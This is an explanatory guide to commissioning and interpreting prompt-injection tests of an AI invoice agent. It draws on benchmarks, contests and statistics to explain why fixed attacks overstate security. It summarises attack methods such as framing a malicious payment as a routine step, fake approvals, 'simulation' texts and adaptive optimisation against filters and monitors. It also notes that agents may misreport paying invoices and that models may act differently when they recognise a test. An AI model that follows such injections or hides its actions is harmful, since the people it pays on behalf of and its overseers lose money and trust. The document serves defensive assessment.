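Results depend heavily on the terms of the test. Beam is an AI model developed by Reflection, whose *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 3.1 per cent. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, gives 72.9 per cent for the same model. Reflection sent one fixed message in tests based on AgentDojo and ran Beam in its own software. PromptArmor used longer business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and based its attacks on methods its researchers had found in real incidents and products. Both figures may be accurate, but neither describes Beam's security in general.

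The company should state the test's goal as a loss it fears, such as a payment made without a matching contract or contract terms sent to an outsider. If the goal is only to "compromise the agent", the testers may spend their time getting it to reveal its instructions, which would do the company little harm.

The agreement should state how the attacker reaches the agent and what they can see. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of attacks typed directly into the chat, but on 3.77 per cent of those hidden in outside content. A malicious email to the invoice agent would be an attack of the second kind.

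Testers should normally see more than an outsider would. In a public Microsoft contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), participants attacked a simulated email assistant without seeing its replies. They succeeded anyway, according to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), which quotes a winner who pointed out that a real attacker would practise on their own account first. A fraudster could likewise rent the invoice agent's software and study it. Giving testers a copy of the agent and its logs saves them the time this would take.

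**Configuration.** The contract should list the exact model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and filters, because small changes can affect the results. Reflection added a short instruction telling models to ignore commands in tool results. This cut the success rate of the same fixed attack from 3.1 to 0.3 per cent for Beam, and from 43.4 to 1.1 per cent for Inkling 1T. A test with the safeguards off can help compare models, but it does not show how secure the company's actual product is.

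**Attempts.** More attempts give the attacker more chances to succeed and more to learn from. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted the strongest attacker in 87 of 100 scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts, but in only 66 when it had up to 320. The contract should set the number of attempts per scenario and the number of times the testers repeat a successful attack. It should also say whether they may carry successful techniques from one scenario to the next, as a real attacker would.

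To tell whether an attack caused a payment, testers should check the test bank's records, because the agent might report that it refused an invoice it had paid. Some outcomes, such as a misleading summary, leave no such record, so testers often use another model to judge them. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, compared a model judge's scores with people's on 99 outputs, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The scores matched exactly for 76.8 per cent of the outputs, so the judge is too unreliable to decide a close result without human checks.

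**Environment.** Most attacks should run against a copy of the system with a fake bank connection, because the testers will make hundreds of attempts and some will work. Unless they are testing memory itself, they should clear the agent's memory between attempts, because a note left by one email could affect the next result. The model may also behave differently if the copy is obviously artificial. Reflection measures how often Beam mentions being tested, but cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

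Some of the conventional testing has to happen in production, because a clean copy would not contain the forgotten service account. The testers need written permission from the company and from any vendor whose systems they touch. The finance director should know the dates, and someone must be able to stop the test immediately.

### Why attacks chosen in advance overstate security

The company must also choose between fixed attacks, which someone wrote before seeing the system, and adaptive ones, which the testers revise after each result. Fixed attacks are cheap and repeatable, so they are good for checking whether an update has made the agent worse, but they are a poor guide to how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

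The best-known evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They attacked 12 published defences, some designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's own rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

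In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly wrote a malicious text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write a better version. Two defences that emphasise the user's request, by marking or repeating it, had let through as little as 1 per cent of fixed attacks but let through more than 95 per cent of these adaptive ones. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate of attacks rose from 2 to 96 per cent.

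Filters did little better. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested let through more than 90 per cent of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71 per cent. Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. They often presented the malicious action as a routine step that the agent had to complete before the user's task, much like the $4,800 invoice. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of genuine business email.

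Knowing how the defence worked helped attackers too. One defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless task and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls. Automated attacks beat it 76 per cent of the time when the attackers didn't know how it worked, and 95 per cent of the time when they did. A company that keeps its defences secret from the testers may therefore get a result that makes them look stronger than they are.

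Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. The participants collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. The participants had an advantage because many of them worked on the same problems, but the result is still a reason to include skilled human testers.

These rates measure what an attacker can achieve with a lot of computing power, and sometimes with access to a filter's confidence scores, not how often an ordinary fraudulent email would work. Later studies found smaller but still substantial gaps. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which used a less intensive search, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0 per cent of adaptive ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates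 of up to 50.0 per cent against defences that had done well on fixed attacks. It tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, so that result may not hold for the strongest models.

An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026) describes an automated attacker that could not improve because it never got a useful signal about which attempts were better. The paper does not count this in its defence's favour, stating that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Buyers can check for this problem by asking the testers to run the same attack on an undefended copy of the agent first. If it fails there too, the attacker is probably too weak for the test to be informative.

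### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan tested how well models resist human attackers in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest it organised with AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 succeeded.

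In each scenario, an agent was working on an ordinary task, such as sorting email or reviewing code, and the participant could write part of what the agent read. To succeed, the participant usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer. Software checked the action in most scenarios, and a model judged the answer.

Every model failed at least sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are shares of all attempts, including drafts that participants never submitted for judging. The rates are much higher when counted by scenario. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A vendor could truthfully quote either 0.5 per cent or 35 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, so a buyer needs to know whether a rate counts attempts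 or scenarios.

The concealment rule also lowers the published rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but only about half of those harmful attempts also met the requirements for the final answer. The 16 per cent figure is more relevant for an invoice agent that works unattended, because the money may be sent before anyone reads the agent's final answer.

Attackers used a group of nearly identical texts to tell the agent it was in a simulation with special controls, and these succeeded in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but those that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Testers who have already beaten a strong model are therefore worth looking for.

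The contest made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in practice. Participants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off their separate filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind. That is too strong, because more skilled attackers could do better.

In other respects, the contest was harder than a real attack. Each attack had a single turn, so participants could not follow up or build trust. A fraudster could write to the invoice agent for weeks and leave notes in its memory that would help the fraud, so a test of that agent should include such a sequence.

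Effort was also uneven, because participants chose their own targets and a few skilled people produced many of the successes. This makes the absolute rates hard to interpret, but it probably matters less for the ranking of models, as most had between 130 and 160 attackers and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate. The reported rates exclude the four scenarios of an opening round. An attack also counted as successful if it worked once, although many successful attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model.

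Dziemian and colleagues planned quarterly updates, but as of early December 2026 Gray Swan does not appear to have published comparable results from a later round. Developers have continued to try the old attacks on new models. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of these attacks now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

### Stronger attackers against newer models

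That improvement could mean that prompt injection is nearly solved, or only that the Arena's attacks have become another fixed set. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in November 2026 with an attacker made of 16 cooperating AI agents. The agents worked in pairs, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. In each scenario, they tried to make the target call a tool unrelated to its task with exactly the right details, for example to record someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor.

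The result depended heavily on which model ran the attack. With any of three weaker Gemini models as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it broke through in 13 of the scenarios. A testing firm with an older attack tool would have reported no successful attacks. Buyers should ask which model the testers' tools use and how many attempts they make.

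Learning from earlier successes also helped Argon. When it attacked the older Gemini 3.8 Flash without any prepared strategies, Gemini resisted in 35 per cent of scenarios. This fell to 5 per cent when Argon could save what had worked and reuse it in later scenarios.

These figures may overstate the danger to a real product, because the researchers switched off the defences outside the model and used mostly harmless target actions, which a model has less reason to refuse. In a smaller test with the defences on and mostly malicious goals, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, using at most 25 attempts in each. The harmless goals are less of a drawback for the invoice agent, however, because an unauthorised payment looks much like its routine payments.

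Newer models are harder to attack. PromptArmor's lowest attack success rate is 2.4 per cent, for Gemini 4 Carbon, while the average across the 21 models it originally tested is 34.9 per cent. A company using one of the more resistant models can expect successful attacks to take its testers more work, and should give them enough time.

### Inserting hostile content inside the system

If every attack email fails, the company still doesn't know why. A spam filter may have stopped the emails, the model may have ignored them, or the payment program may have refused the request. If the spam filter stopped them all, the agent could be defenceless against the first email that gets past it.

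Ghosh and colleagues, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, test an agentic system by inserting hostile text at chosen points inside it and observing the effect at several later points. They applied this method to a research assistant that searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report. To test the summarising step, they added malicious text directly to the search results, so they did not have to write a document that the search would find.

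One study used 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack 5 times, for 2,310 runs. Observations at three points in each run showed where attacks weakened. For attacks that hid text in outside sources, the average risk score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.38 after the first summary to 0.17 in the final report. For harmful requests from the user, it rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44. The later steps therefore gave some protection against outsiders but none against a malicious user.

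At least one attack succeeded in 19 of the 22 scenarios, a serious weakness that an average can hide. The researchers then added an instruction to the final step not to include unrelated links or text. This roughly halved the risk in the scenarios they retested, but some attacks still succeeded in each. The assistant follows a fixed sequence of steps, so an agent that chooses its own tools could respond differently.

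For the invoice agent, the testers can use the paths in the architecture diagram to choose insertion points:

- **After the email filter,** to see how the model handles a message the filter would have stopped.
- **In a contract from the archive,** to see whether the agent follows instructions in a document it has reason to trust.
- **In a note in memory,** to see whether it affects a later invoice.
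- **In the model's request to the payment program,** to see whether the program enforces its limits even when the model is fully under an attacker's control.

The testers then record what the model requested, what the program allowed and what changed in the bank's records. In the last of these tests, they can write the request themselves instead of persuading the model to make it.

A successful insertion does not show that an outsider could get text to that point. If only the legal department can add contracts to the archive, an attack through a contract requires either an insider or a dishonest supplier whose wording survives review. The testers should therefore report insertions separately from full attacks that began with an ordinary email. The company needs both kinds of result, because full attacks show what an outsider can do today and insertions show what would happen if one defence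 failed.

### What a usable report contains

Someone who was not present should be able to tell from the report what the testers attacked, how, and with what result. It should include:

- the dates, the exact configuration and any differences between the test copy and production;
- the attacker's goal, access and knowledge of the defences;
- the number of scenarios, different attacks and repeats, including all failures;
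- the rule for counting a success, with logs and bank records for each one;
- the point at which each type of attack stopped;
- the share of ordinary invoices the agent handled correctly in the same configuration;
- the conventional findings, such as the service account, with the steps needed to reproduce them;
- anything the testers left out or could not reach;
- the results of retesting after the company made its repairs.

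The ordinary invoices matter because an agent that does very little is hard to misuse. In Reflection's tests, only 1.2 per cent of attacks on a model called Nemotron 3 Ultra succeeded, but the model completed just 60.8 per cent of tasks when not under attack. Reflection warns that the low attack success rate is partly due to the model failing to act at all.

The full text of successful attacks should go in a restricted appendix. The engineers need it to reproduce the problem, but a fraudster could also use it. The board can understand the finding from a description of the method.

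A poor report often gives a single percentage without the number of attempts, or a large number of "prompts" without the goals of the attacks. It may rely on a public set of attacks that the model's developer has had months to train against. Other warning signs are using only a model to check whether money moved, testing with an account that has fewer permissions than the real agent, and presenting a list of scanner results as "AI red teaming". If the testers also sell a filter that would fix the main problem, the company should ask them to repeat the successful attacks with the filter on, then make the same number of attempts to get around it.

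## What a test result allows one to conclude

Suppose the vendor responds to the penetration test by adding an email filter and rewording the agent's instructions. The testers then send the invoice agent 300 new attack emails, and none causes an unauthorised payment. The finance director asks whether the problem is solved. The testers can say only how high the success rate of such attacks could still be, given that all 300 failed.

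### How much a clean result rules out

If a single attack succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, this is 4.9 per cent. An agent that falls for one attack in a hundred would therefore pass this test about one time in twenty, and a weaker agent would pass less often.

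Statisticians usually set the cut-off at 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 attempts, this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The 300 failed emails therefore give a bound of 1 per cent, while 20 would have given 14 per cent. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the testers need 2,995 independent attempts without a success. If one attempt succeeds, the bound only rises to about 0.16 per cent, but the company should still fix the weakness it exploited.

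The bound means that an agent with a higher true rate would produce such a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. This is not the same as a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is lower, because how confident the assessor should be also depends on what they had reason to believe before the test.

Even an attack success rate of 0.1 per cent may be too high for an agent that strangers can email as often as they like. At that rate, someone who sends 1,000 independent attack emails has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The rate applies only to attacks, so multiplying it by the agent's 40,000 messages a year would not give the number of frauds.

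### The email challenge

Fernando Irarrázaval ran a much larger public test. He gave some secrets to an AI assistant built with the OpenClaw software and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then invited people to extract them by email. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that nobody succeeded in about 6,000 attempts.

If those attempts were independent, the upper bound is 0.05 per cent. They almost certainly were not, because many participants will have tried the same well-known tricks. If the 6,000 emails contained 50 distinct attacks, and all versions of an attack would succeed or fail together, the bound is about 6 per cent. The figure of 50 is an assumption, but it shows that the bound can change more than a hundredfold for the same number of emails.

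Most real tests fall between these extremes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction for groups of similar attempts, dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose testers send the invoice agent 3,000 emails, made from 120 templates with 25 versions of each. If ρ is only 0.1, the 3,000 emails count as about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.34 per cent. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but similarity between attempts always weakens a clean result.

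Both bounds for Irarrázaval's challenge assume that future attacks resemble the ones people tried, so neither covers an attacker with a new method. Willison sees the outcome as a sign that developers' training has made these attacks much harder, but would still not use such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

The assistant also had an easier job than the invoice agent. Its instructions were never to reveal credentials, run code or send data out because of an email. The invoice agent cannot follow a comparable rule, because its purpose is to pay people who email it. An assessor would also want to know how many of the 6,000 emails reached the model, because Google suspended the account at one point for receiving too much mail.

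### Why a success rate needs a number of attempts

In most tests of agents, some attacks succeed, and the success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. AI developers publish these rates in system cards, which report a new model's test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses a benchmark developed from Gray Swan's Arena. The benchmark contains 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks by human contestants that were chosen because they had worked against several models.

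On this benchmark, 3.1 per cent of single attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, while an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time. If each attempt had an independent 3.1 per cent chance of success, the rate within 15 attempts would have been 1 − 0.969^15, or about 38 per cent.

The difference can arise because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. If attacks never succeed in 78 of 100 scenarios but succeed on 14 per cent of attempts in the other 22, the average success rate for a single attempt is 3.1 per cent. With fifteen attempts per scenario, attacks will succeed at least once in most of the 22 but in none of the others, so the overall rate is only about 20 per cent of scenarios. Related attempts have a similar effect, because if one version of a trick fails in a scenario, the next will probably fail there too. The two published rates don't show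 how much each explanation contributes.

This matters to a buyer because a company usually runs one agent, not an average of 100. In the imaginary example, the published 20 per cent would be wrong for both kinds of agent, because one like the 22 weak scenarios would be compromised within 15 attempts about 90 per cent of the time, and one like the other 78 never would be.

The gap between the measured success rate and the one calculated by assuming independent attempts can widen with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another Gray Swan benchmark, in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Had the attempts been independent, the rate after 100 would have been 99 per cent. An attacker who learns from each failure can also succeed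 more often than the formula predicts. Testers should therefore measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for one attempt.

Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rates in the July comparison, at 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) concludes that developers are getting much better at blocking specific kinds of attack, but maintains that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general.

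### Newer models and stronger attackers

The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published in September, reports results on a larger edition of the same benchmark (37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks). Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1 per cent of single attempts and 1.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. The lowest 15-attempt rate for another developer's model was 9.2 per cent, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent.

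Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0 per cent in July to 4.8 per cent in September. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* put the July rate for Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, at 2.8 per cent; by September it was 6.5 per cent. These increases probably reflect the new scenarios and attacks more than any change in the models. A buyer can compare models within one edition of the benchmark, but shouldn't compare July's 2.0 per cent with September's 1.0 per cent.

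As in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, results in the card depend heavily on the attacker. Anthropic tests its models on 40 coding scenarios with an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which makes 200 attempts in each. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, which it trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The results for Opus 5, with the model reasoning before it answers, were:

| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
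|---|---|---|
| July, original attacker | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| September, original attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| September, stronger attacker, with a filter on tool results | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistic because it practised on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on. That is a good reason not to expect ordinary criminals to succeed 91 per cent of the time. However, the original attacker had practised on those scenarios too, so practice cannot explain the jump from 2.68 to 90.93 per cent. Anyone who saw only the first two rows would have greatly overestimated how well Opus 5 resists a capable attacker.

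The smaller rise between July and September probably has a different cause. In Anthropic's newer tests, safety filters pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of the model under test. In the September tests with the original attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 57 per cent of the valid answers in the test of Opus 5 and 95 per cent in the test of Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's published success rate of 9.26 per cent on that test therefore mostly describes Opus 4.8.

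None of the attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.8 per cent on the attack success rate, but it assumes that the requests were independent, and they came from at most 40 scenarios. The filters had also removed the requests that looked most like hacking. A customer's agent may trigger the filters more or less often than these coding tasks did, so the attack success rate could differ from the published one even though the product is the same.

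Published figures can also contain plain mistakes. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason first because a default setting had changed. The September card corrects this.

The Decoder's headline about browser attacks refers to another test with no successful attacks. Opus 5, with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, faced ten attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. Without the safeguards, 3.7 per cent of attempts succeeded. With them, the upper bound on the success rate is 0.23 per cent if all 1,290 attempts were independent, and 2.3 per cent if the ten attempts within a scenario always succeed or fail together. According to the later card, the attacks in its version of this test were developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. A clean result against such attacks is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well an attacker could do after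 practising on Opus 5 with the safeguards on.

### When a clean test is strong evidence

An upper bound does not tell an assessor how far to change their mind. Kaur approaches this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two assumptions. If p_u is an unacceptable success rate and p_s an acceptable one, the ratio for n independent attempts without a success is:

[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

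A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely under either rate, so it provides no evidence. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more strongly a clean result favours the acceptable rate.

Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of attacks on the invoice agent succeed, and 520 independent attempts all fail. That result is 0.07 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower, so the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 to about 7 per cent. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability of the higher rate falls only to 44 per cent, because an agent with either rate would probably pass the test.

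Kaur calculates how many independent attempts a clean result needs at different rates. In the last two rows, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable rate.

| What the clean result should achieve | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound at this rate, with 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of the unacceptable rate cut by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
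| Odds of the unacceptable rate cut to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent attempts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For rarer failures, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of larger tests.

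Kaur assumed a budget of 100,000, but computing costs may allow more. Irarrázaval spent about $500 on 6,000 emails, or roughly 8 cents each. At that price, 300,000 would cost about $25,000, which a large company could afford for an important system. Inventing 300,000 attacks that differ enough to count as independent would be harder than paying for them. For the invoice agent, having the payment program enforce purchase orders would cost less than trying to prove that the model almost never makes a mistake.

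Kaur also argues, correctly, that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, for example by a factor of 1.4 with 520 attempts and an unacceptable rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, an assessor would expect about five successful attacks, so seeing only one is also evidence for a lower rate. However, this comparison applies only to estimating a rate. If the testers can repeat the one successful attack, they have also shown that the agent can make an unauthorised payment, and a criminal would reuse that attack instead of picking another at random.

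When attackers adapt, the calculation has to count whole campaigns. If an expert sends 100 emails, each based on the response to the last, Kaur counts them as one attempt. A single campaign can still be informative. Suppose a testing team would break an unsafe agent 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the agent is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of attacks would need about 4,400 attempts, all unsuccessful, to reduce the odds as much if the unacceptable success rate were 0.1 per cent.

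If the team would also break a safe agent 85 per cent of the time, five failed campaigns together would provide slightly less evidence than that one. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones for a typical testing firm. The trial attack on an undefended copy of the agent, which buyers should request anyway, would at least show whether the team can break an unsafe agent.

Kaur's employer, APIsec, sells security testing and could benefit from the conclusion that skilled attackers provide better evidence than fixed benchmarks. But the mathematics is simple enough for anyone to check. Kaur also defends ordinary benchmarks where failures are common enough to show up, which does little to promote APIsec's business.

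### Thousands of successes from one trick

Similar attempts also cause problems when attacks succeed. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November 2026 study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks. PISmith broke 68.75 per cent of the tasks with 7,132 successful attacks, and RL-Hammer broke 33.39 per cent with 4,282.

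The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's, and tested both with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. PISmith's collection of attacks was larger, but the copy trained on it resisted the new attacks less well. At worst, attackers hijacked that copy in 19 of 40 tasks and the other in 11.

The researchers think that once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it keeps reusing that trick in different words. Both tools had rules to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its rule by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents another attack tool, points out that the field has no fixed, shared classification of injection techniques for comparing attackers and benchmarks.

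With only 40 tasks, chance could account for part of the difference between 19 and 11, and the researchers chose the tasks because simple attacks could break them. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The study measured how useful the attacks were for training, so it is only indirect evidence about test reports. But if thousands of successful attacks can rely on the same few tricks, the number of successes is a poor measure of how many weaknesses the testers found.

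The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and rewards the attacking tool for finding a new technique. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time, on average, against two small models trained with PIPETTE. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks.

Buyers can ask testers to sort their attacks in the same way. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) also recommends tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success rate. Suppose the invoice agent's testers report 142 successful emails, of which 139 present the payment as a routine step in checking a contract and three falsely claim a manager's approval. The company then has two weaknesses to fix. A filter that stopped the 139 would make the success rate very low but leave the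 second weakness in place.

The categories should describe the trick rather than the business setting. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* draws on 1,433 successful attacks from a competition. A fake executive approval fooled an expenses agent, and essentially the same persuasion made a supply agent order 50 times too much. Testers can therefore try tricks from other industries on the invoice agent, and a long list of invoice scenarios may contain fewer distinct attacks than it seems to.

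### From the test to daily use

After a clean test with 3,000 emails from 120 templates, the testers could write: "None of these emails caused the agent, in its November configuration, to make an unauthorised payment. For attacks of these kinds, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is 2.5 per cent, even if all versions of a template succeed or fail together." Applying that statement to the coming year requires further assumptions, which could be false for several reasons.

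The agent's permissions may change after the test. If the company raises the daily payment limit from $5,000 to $50,000, the success rate may stay the same while a successful attack costs ten times as much. If it adds a tool for issuing refunds, attackers gain a goal that nobody has tested. One also cannot use a result for payments to put an upper limit on the risk that the agent leaks contracts.

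The model may also change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, about two months after the card for Fable 5.1. The results in that card do not carry over to the new version. An assessor should ask the vendor which model the agent uses, whether another model answers when a filter intervenes, and who decides when to switch models.

New attack methods can make a good result outdated even if the agent stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models already scored too well on common robustness tests for the tests to reveal much, and introduces a model trained to find further weaknesses. PromptArmor says its benchmark is the only known one with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, that model's clean results on other benchmarks reflected the limits of their attacks.

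Testers can't easily check how closely their attacks match those of criminals. Kaur compared two benchmarks with about 9,000 real chatbot requests and found little similarity, but those requests came from ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

Finally, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as Reflection cautioned about Beam. Anthropic found signs of this in Fable 5.1's internal activity, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. This evidence concerns tests of general conduct and does not show that awareness lowered any prompt-injection rate. But a model that is more suspicious during a test than in use would make the invoice agent look safer than it is, and sending more test emails would not correct the error.

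The company can check whether the agent behaves differently during testing by comparing its ordinary work in the test copy and in production. If the agent refers 15 per cent of genuine invoices to an employee during the test but only 4 per cent in normal use, the assessor should find out why before relying on the test. Similar percentages would suggest that the agent handles routine invoices the same way in both settings, though it might still treat an obvious attack differently.

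## Estimating the loss

A success rate alone does not tell the finance director whether a control is worth its price. For that, the assessor has to turn the findings into money:

expected annual loss = hostile events a year × chance that each succeeds × loss per success

The company originally set up the invoice agent to release payments of up to $120,000 each. If 20 of its 40,000 messages a year are fraud attempts, 2 per cent of those attempts succeed, and each success costs one payment of $120,000, the expected loss under this setup is 20 × 0.02 × $120,000, or $48,000 a year.

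An attack's chance of success depends on the chance that the AI system fails and the chance that the failure causes harm once the controls have acted. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed evaluation method that nobody has yet validated, separates the two. If the model requests a fraudulent payment in 10 per cent of attacks and the payment program blocks 80 per cent of those requests, 2 per cent of attacks succeed. A better model would lower the 10 per cent, and a stricter payment program would raise the 80 per cent.

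The formula covers one scenario at a time. The agent's own mistakes, such as paying a genuine invoice twice, need a separate estimate based on all 40,000 messages. The assessor can add the expected losses from different scenarios, even if the scenarios are related, as long as no loss is counted twice.

### FAIR and its use of ranges

Single figures hide how uncertain the inputs are, so FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a widely used method for expressing cyber risk in money, uses ranges. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". Frequency is the number of threat events multiplied by "susceptibility", the chance that a threat event becomes a loss. Magnitude includes direct losses, such as the stolen payment, and secondary losses from how customers, regulators and others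 react.

An analyst might enter a range of 5 to 60 hostile messages a year, with 20 as the most likely number, and similar ranges for the other factors. In a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value from each range, calculates the year's loss and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst can then report the chance of losing more than a given amount. Even with fixed inputs, the invoice agent has about a one-in-three chance of losing at least $120,000 in a year, if the attempts are independent.

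The main weakness of FAIR is that analysts have to supply the ranges themselves. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, object that FAIR does not prescribe a complete procedure for collecting data or for choosing and validating distributions. They trained a model on security data from 110,924 machines at 23 organisations to predict which machines would be involved in an incident the following week. Given one machine that had an incident and one that did not, the model would rank the first as riskier about 90 per cent of the time. But it does not estimate financial losses, and few companies have a comparable history for their agents.

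FAIR's most detailed layer is also a poor fit for language models. It compares the attacker's skill with the strength of the controls, both as percentiles, and assumes that an attacker who exceeds the controls always succeeds. But the penetration testers' $4,800 invoice worked in only 4 of 20 attempts against the same agent. FAIR lets analysts work at a higher level, so an assessor can use a measured success rate instead.

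### Checking FAIR's examples for AI

The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* adapts the method to generative AI in five steps, from identifying the source of the risk to choosing a treatment. Its sample result is a 5 per cent chance that employees will leak sensitive information through a language model in the next year, at a cost of $5 million. That is an expected loss of $250,000, but the sample gives no range for the probability or the cost.

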